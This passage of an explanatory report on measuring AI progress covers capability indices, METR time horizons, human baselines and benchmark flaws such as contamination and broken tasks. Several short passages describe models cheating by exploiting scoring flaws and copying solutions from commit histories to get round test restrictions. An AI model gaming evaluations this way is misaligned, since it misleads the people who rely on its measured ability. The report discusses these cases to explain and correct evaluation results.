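3. Model B scores 12% on the hard test. The log-odds of 12% are −2, so the hard test is 2 units above B.
4. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so it is level with that test, and therefore 4 units above A.

Models A and C have no test in common, but the chain gives a numerical distance between them and predicts that A would score about 2% on the hard test.

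In practice the slopes are unknown and the scores contain noise, so a computer has to estimate all the values together. It starts with the same values for all models and benchmarks, predicts every score, and adjusts the values until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A mild penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models link the tests too weakly.

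The scores alone can't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so a one-unit gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of a right answer on WinoGrande by about 2.7. The calculation uses no human baseline, which avoids the problem of deciding whose performance counts but also leaves the numbers without an everyday meaning.

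### The trend and its acceleration

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year from 2023 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, the middle estimate was 0.54, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual tests.

In a version of the analysis that includes older models, GPT-5 scores about 1 unit above GPT-4, while GPT-4 scores about 0.6 units above GPT-3. Many people nevertheless found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed this gain less because it came gradually, with models such as GPT-4o and o3 in between. They also warn that the data on older models are sparse.

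To check whether the pace of progress had changed, they fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the record-setting models. The lines fit best when they met at April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. Including data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7.

This is better evidence of acceleration than a row of steep curves, because the method takes into account how hard each test is. But the factor alone makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure on simulated histories in which the pace of progress never changed, they still detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. They had set a factor of 2 as the threshold for an acceleration, and the factor in the real data was just below that. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to look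 further.

The shape of the trend also depends on the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose mainly because it is simple. Straight lines that stop at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about equally well. There is therefore some doubt about whether a unit near the top of the scale represents the same amount of progress as a unit near the bottom, and comparing the speed of progress before and after 2024 requires that it does. The hardest benchmarks add to this doubt because, when nearly all models score close to 0%, the curve is flat and the scores give little information about how much harder the test is. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high.

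Epoch AI applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive and reports in different units. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models. Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI corrects each benchmark for guessing and known faults. For example, it found errors in 40% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, so it rescales scores on that set to make the highest achievable result count as 100%. If no model can earn credit for a faulty problem, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% becomes about 63%.

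When a model has several results on a benchmark from runs with different thinking times, Epoch AI uses the highest. The index therefore reflects a model's best performance, and someone who runs the model with less thinking time may get worse results. All index values are calculated together, so adding new benchmarks can also change the scores of old models. For this reason, values are best compared within the same edition of the index.

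### What one number leaves out

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but the assumption is still a useful approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curves account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI examined much the same data and found that the first component was general capability and the second, which he called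 "Claudiness", was a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The mix of benchmarks also affects the result. This method has no explicit weights like those Hendrycks and colleagues assign, but a field with many benchmarks influences the estimates more than a field with few. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. Ho and colleagues believe their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that improved only at reading clocks would score barely higher on this scale.

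### Placing people on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the numbers meaningful by including human results. It sorted its collection of human baselines into groups and treated each group as if it were another AI model with a few test scores. The table lists each group's resulting capability and the scores used to calculate it.

| Group | Capability | Scores behind the estimate |
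|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

The order is what most people would expect. Skilled generalists score just below Claude 3 Opus, and domain experts score level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Lab refitted the scale, so its numbers differ slightly from those of Ho and colleagues. GPT-5, the strongest model in the Lab's data, scores 2.81 instead of 2.65.

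The right-hand column shows how little evidence supports each position. The domain expert's position is based on two groups who took the same science test and on the MMLU figure, which was estimated rather than measured. One of the committee's two figures, for PRBench Finance, measures how often experts agreed with each other.

The top performer combines the scores of a mathematics olympiad medallist and a champion at recognising places, and probably no living person is both. OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's score on MATH, but Ho and colleagues put o1 at only 2.28, more than two units below the top performer. Most of that difference therefore probably comes from the champion's score on GeoBench. The Lab forecasts that models will reach the top performer's level between May 2027 and March 2028. Two scores from specialists in unrelated fields are far too little data to support a range as narrow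 as ten months, and the Lab itself advises caution because human data are so sparse.

The Lab had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get the expected order. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

This odd result arises because the scale rates a benchmark as hard when AI models do badly on it, whether or not people find it hard. Many of the average human's scores come from tests of common sense and simple perception, which are easy for people but were long difficult for models. Three volunteers got everything right on a test of simple visual physics, and nine non-specialists scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. The calculation treats these results as evidence of great capability. Skilled generalists mostly took difficult academic tests such as GPQA Diamond, where they scored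 below chance.

Missing data partly explain why the average human ranked above most of the expert groups. Researchers rarely give the hardest science tests to average people, so low scores on those tests don't pull down the average human's estimate. To check this, the Lab filled some of the gaps with its own guesses. Most of the expert groups then moved above the average human, who still ranked too high. The Lab expects that more real data would probably correct the order.

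Better data could well correct the order of the human groups, but they can't make people and models fit on one axis. If predicted scores on every test rise with a single capability value, whoever has the higher value must have the higher predicted score on every test. In September 2025, people were far ahead of every model on the clock-reading test ClockBench, so the people must have the higher value. On MMLU, GPT-4o, by then an old model, was far ahead of the crowd workers, so the model must have the higher value. If those crowd workers read clocks about as well as the people in the ClockBench study, no pair of values can fit both results.

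A single axis works much better for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people. Most models learned from similar data by similar methods, so the same tests tend to be hard for them. The order of difficulty is usually similar from person to person too, so someone who can solve doctoral-level chemistry problems can also read a clock. But the order is different for models, and a model can solve the chemistry problems yet misread the clock.

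Leaving out the eight benchmarks therefore makes the average person look easier to overtake, because those are the tests on which ordinary people did best compared with models. The Lab kept the tests whose order of difficulty is roughly the same for humans and AI, mainly technical and scientific ones, and it limits its claims to those fields. It is now working on a version with several axes, which Ho and colleagues also suggest. On such a scale, people can be ahead of a model on one axis and behind it on another, so there is no single human line to cross.

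## Measuring models by the time people need for a task

Minutes and hours have an everyday meaning that the units of a latent capability scale lack. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

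A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long a model can work on its own. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements, METR explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR has people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as a one-hour task, because the square root of 30 × 120 is 60. A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success from the length of the task:

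probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and the probability of success is 50%.

With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the odds of success are h / t. Suppose model A completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 60 minutes, which is halfway between those lengths on a logarithmic scale (√(15 × 240) = 60). Model A therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The table compares it with a later model B, whose 50% horizon is four hours.

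| Time people need | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% |

On an ordinary benchmark with equal numbers of these tasks, the score would rise from 50% to 68%. The time horizon quadruples.

This is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases it on how long people take. If capability on such a scale rises by equal steps, the horizon grows by equal factors, so a straight line on one chart and an exponential on another can describe the same progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, recommends looking at the whole curve, which contains more information than its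 50% point.

### Why there is no human line

This chart measures the length of each task by the time people need for it, whereas the other charts use human performance as a score that models can overtake. A two-hour horizon is therefore neither above nor below the human level.

One could create a human line by fitting the same curve to the successes and failures of the people who attempted the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues did this, they got a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although they paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. OpenAI's o3, whose horizon in the same paper is 110 minutes, would be superhuman by that standard. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because their payment scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

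The time horizon has no upper limit of 100%, but the longest tasks in the suite limit how long a horizon METR can measure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. If a model solved every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. The original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

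Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this limit. It solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to tasks that take a person a working year, therefore leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours.

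### The tasks and the people

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections:

- 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password
- 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take between one minute and 30 hours
- 7 machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours

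METR employees did the shortest tasks, and contractors did the rest. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In total, people spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts.

People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people, because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom. Kwa and colleagues note that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones. This bias probably makes the method understate what models can do.

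METR (2026) released a revised suite in January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

The number of long tasks more than doubled to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The horizons of the newest models depend mostly on these long tasks. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times and those for short tasks were right, the newest models' horizons would be roughly twice as long as they should be, and the trend would be too steep.

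### Horizons from 2019 to 2026

The first value in the table comes from Kwa and colleagues, the next five from METR's January release, and the last from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
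| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals are wide, but the errors tend to go in the same direction for all models. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single value.

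In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. A work week would be close to her 80th percentile, but the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

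### How the method changes the trend

Kwa and colleagues first calculated a doubling time of 207 days. METR's January release gives several others, depending on which models and tasks are included.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
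| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Forecasts depend most on the period used to estimate the trend. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings. Models would reach a working month in the summer of 2028 at the rate since 2019, or in early 2027 at the rate since 2024. The shorter period better reflects current methods of building models, but it includes fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it rested on only seven models.

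Changing the tasks also made recent progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new suite, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figure for the period since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old values for models from before 2023.

METR also changed its harness. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the harness, since random variation between runs also affects the estimates.

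In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop equals about four weeks of progress at the rate since 2024, or about six weeks at the rate since 2023, which is small compared with the effect of measuring the rate over a different period.

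Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and counting such a run as a success lengthens the model's horizon. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for these runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. In the January revision, METR also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit.

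In the 2025 paper, horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but they doubled almost equally fast, every 204 days compared with 207. On a logarithmic chart, the 80% line therefore runs below the 50% line and roughly parallel to it.

### People who are new to the code

The contractors usually knew little or nothing about the project they worked on. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by using five real issues from METR's software. Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and took a contractor 81 minutes. The models' results on these issues were consistent with their measured time horizons only when task length was based on the contractors' times.

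METR replies that its two-hour tasks represent what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. At the ratios from this small test, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time.

A constant ratio would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, but the ratio may vary with the task. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software problems, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. Using these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates fell furthest below contractors' times on easy problems. This makes older models look weaker and the trend steeper, so the choice of people can affect the trend's slope as well as its level.

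Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the results depend on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. More than 800 attempts is respectable for a benchmark, but his criticism is fair for the longest tasks, where measured times are scarce. Kwa and colleagues argue that their forecast of rapid automation would hold even with a tenfold error, which equals 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years at their rate. Their argument covers an error that is the same for all tasks, but not one that grows with task length.

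### The 50% success rate

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. The 99% horizon could be much shorter than the 50% horizon. If the slope is 1, the odds formula makes it one ninety-ninth as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes.

METR replies that accurately measuring a horizon at a higher success rate would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, because the 50% and 80% trends are. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but a 50% horizon still doesn't measure reliable work.

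A 50% success rate is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those, but retrying the ones it always fails won't help.

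### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. They involve no other people or AI agents, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people, that its goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them as on less messy ones. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. Progress on these tasks may therefore be faster than on others.

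METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model's time horizon therefore depends on the kind of task.

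The November update includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for AI agents on real research tasks inside the company.

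| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can roughly estimate the horizon by drawing METR's curve through the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. This puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled quickly, about every five months, but 2.2 hours is far below the work week reported for METR's tasks. If OpenAI's time estimates assume researchers who already know the code, that could explain much of the gap.

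At 80% success, the same curves give 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is almost no growth. These values are very uncertain because they are far below the two to eight hours the data cover. But Naam also finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's argument that horizons grow at similar rates at different success levels may therefore not hold for research work inside a company.

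## Score gains that come from the test itself

A model's score can rise without any change in its ability, for example because the test questions were in its training data or because the testers gave it better software. Faulty questions can also hold scores down, and scores then jump when somebody fixes the test. Researchers have measured several of these effects well enough to compare them with the gains on the charts.

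### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are public. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can let the model recall an answer it would otherwise have to work out.

One way to measure the effect is to write a new test as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. To check that the two sets were similarly hard, the researchers measured how many problems people could solve in 15 minutes. People averaged 4.07 on the old set and 4.36 on the new one.

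Models' accuracy was up to about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of them.

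The best models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues think these models could reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They argue this because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model.

A model can score the same on GSM8K and GSM1k and still have gained a small advantage from contamination. The researchers discarded any new problem that a second person answered differently, so GSM1k probably has fewer errors in its answer key than GSM8K. A model that had seen neither set should therefore do slightly better on GSM1k, as several Claude models did.

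By 2026, there was clear evidence that contamination affected leading models on a harder test, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines this set of 500 real software problems, which come from 12 open-source projects, so the original fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from three companies about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of it, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's ID.

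OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model knew, so this experiment proves contamination but doesn't measure its effect on scores. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is a better clue to the size of that effect. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

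If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 problems only because of such knowledge, contamination added 6.2 points to its score. The effect could be smaller, because some solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because the model may also have remembered fixes for ordinary problems. A 6-point effect would be large for this benchmark, since the best score rose by the same amount, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before the audit.

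### Faulty questions

OpenAI began the audit because progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed and it wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires a detail the description doesn't mention, such as the name of a function. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those described. In one problem, for example, the description covers a single bug but the tests cover three.

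The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, though the other 362 problems may contain faults too. If those 82 problems can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can score at most about 84%. A model at 80.9% would be close to that limit, which could explain why progress had slowed. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

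Faults like these keep a model below the human line only if they lower its score more than they lower people's scores. People who take the same faulty test also fail the impossible questions, so the human baseline drops too. But some baselines, such as the 89.8% for MMLU, are estimates of what experts ought to score. Faulty questions lower the model's score but not the estimate, so the model may appear worse than experts when it is equally good.

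Errors in a test's answer key can also lift a model above the human line. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the key is wrong for 10. People answer 95% of the 90 sound questions correctly and get no credit for the faulty ones, so they score 85.5%. A model answers only 90% of the sound questions correctly, but it has learned the key's wrong answers to 5 of the faulty ones. It scores 81 + 5 = 86% and appears better than people, although it is worse on the sound questions.

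Fixing errors in a test can also raise scores and look like progress. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on Tier 4, and adjusting for the faulty problems raises this to about 63%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Up to 25 points of the apparent 60-point gain may therefore come from the repairs, though the remaining 34 points or so would still be a large improvement.

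### A replacement with faults in both directions

After the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

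If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 73% by the first count (200 broken tasks) and 66% by the second (249). The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or at least 105 by the second.

Part of the explanation is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed roughly 26 to 36 tasks with other faults, such as requirements missing from the description. It may have guessed the requirements or known the original fix. The reviewers may also have been too strict.

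Some models looked up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. A commit history records every change to a program, so it could include the fix the model was supposed to write. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says it hides this history and blocks access to GitHub during its own tests, but warns that more capable models may find other ways around the task.

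The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The broken tasks were there from the start, so they alone can't explain most of the rise. But a model that gets better at searching through files also gets better at finding old fixes, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this contributed.

### The 42% error rate in the AI Index

According to the 2026 AI Index, invalid questions make up between 2% and 42% of widely used benchmarks, and GSM8K has the highest share. Stanford HAI took these figures from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), but that study measured something else.

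Truong and colleagues looked for questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers doesn't fit the rest of the test. On a sound test, models that get one question right tend to do well on the others. If weak models pass a question that strong models fail, its wording, answer key or automated grading may be faulty. The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks from most to least suspicious, and reviewers checked the top 50 in each.

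Precision@50 is the share of the 50 questions picked by the method that the reviewers confirmed as faulty. It measures how well the method finds faulty questions. It can't give the error rate of the whole benchmark, because the method picks the questions most likely to be faulty.

The chart in the AI Index has "Precision@50" on its axis, but the text describes the same values as invalid-question rates. The values also seem to be wrong. One question out of 50 is 2%, so every value should be an even number, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues also report a highest value of 84%, twice the chart's 42%. The chart therefore probably shows the number of faulty questions out of 50, with a percent sign added by mistake.

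The table converts four of the values on that assumption. The last column gives these confirmed faults as a share of the whole benchmark. This share is a minimum because reviewers checked only 50 questions.

| Benchmark | Figure in the AI Index | Probable meaning | Minimum share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42% | 42 of 50 (84%) | 4.2% |
| Five MMLU subjects | 31% | 31 of 50 (62%) | 5.5% |
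| MedQA (medical exams) | 23% | 23 of 50 (46%) | 2.3% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 2% | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.7% |

An article on Stanford HAI's website describes the result correctly, quoting Truong as saying that more than eight in ten of the questions "flagged for review" had demonstrable flaws.

GSM8K has a better estimate of the true rate of invalid questions, which is about 10%. An earlier revision of the benchmark found 88 of 997 questions ambiguous or wrongly marked, and Truong's reviewer found 16 more invalid ones. The rate was higher under one grading program, which accepted "$7" as an answer but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid under that program, nearly all because of grading. A better program would fix those without any change to the questions.

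Even an error rate of 10% or less can greatly change rankings when models score close together. In one group of models, DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after GSM8K was revised.

### Familiar wording

A model may do well on a problem because it recognizes the words, even if it has never seen that exact problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested this with planning tasks, in which a system must find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, such as delivering packages by truck between cities. They generated 360 new tasks and made a second version of each, replacing all the names, such as "truck" and "drive", with random strings. The logical structure stayed the same, and a program checked every plan.

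| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Best specialized planning program | 234 | 234 | 100% |

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer planning tasks when random names replaced the meaningful ones. Whether that difference is an artefact depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure reasoning about pure structure, the normal version overstates the model's ability. But real planning problems involve familiar things such as trucks, and using knowledge about them is a skill. People would probably also do worse with random names, though Corrêa and colleagues compared the models only with planning programs.

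Despite the disguise, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight types of task from their structure alone, as its written reasoning shows. One was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The results don't suggest that recognition helped it much, even though it could have read about these puzzles in training. It solved 7 fewer tasks in the four types it recognized (97 instead of 104) and also 7 fewer in the four it didn't (134 instead of 141).

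### Publishing the best of many versions

Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena let a few favored companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the study covered.

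A rating always includes some luck, since it depends on which users voted and what they asked. A company that tests ten versions of a model and picks the one with the highest rating is therefore selecting partly for luck. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real site and found that choosing among them gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

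Under the usual chess rating formula, a 100-point lead means users prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 64% of the time. In March 2026 only 22 points separated the best models of the top four companies, so users would prefer the first to the fourth about 53% of the time. Selecting among versions could easily decide the order at the top. It can't explain much of the progress since early 2023. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's best model was then rated 1,322 and Google's 1,117. By March 2026 Google's best model had reached 1,494.

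Companies can also tune a model to what Arena's users like. Singh and colleagues showed that training on more data like Arena's improves results on tests derived from Arena. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialized versions of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rank, and said it might also have trained on test data. Meta disputed these claims.

Arena has no human line, but on an ordinary benchmark, picking the best of several versions can also raise a model's score above the human line. On a 198-question test, chance alone can easily move a score of about 93% by nearly 2 points in either direction. The best of ten equally good versions could then score up to about 3 points above their average.

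### The software around the model

On SWE-bench Pro, the harness changes both the scores and the ranking. CAIS runs every model in the same simple harness, which gives the model only a command line. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the harness OpenAI makes for them.

| Model | CAIS's standard harness | Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
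| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

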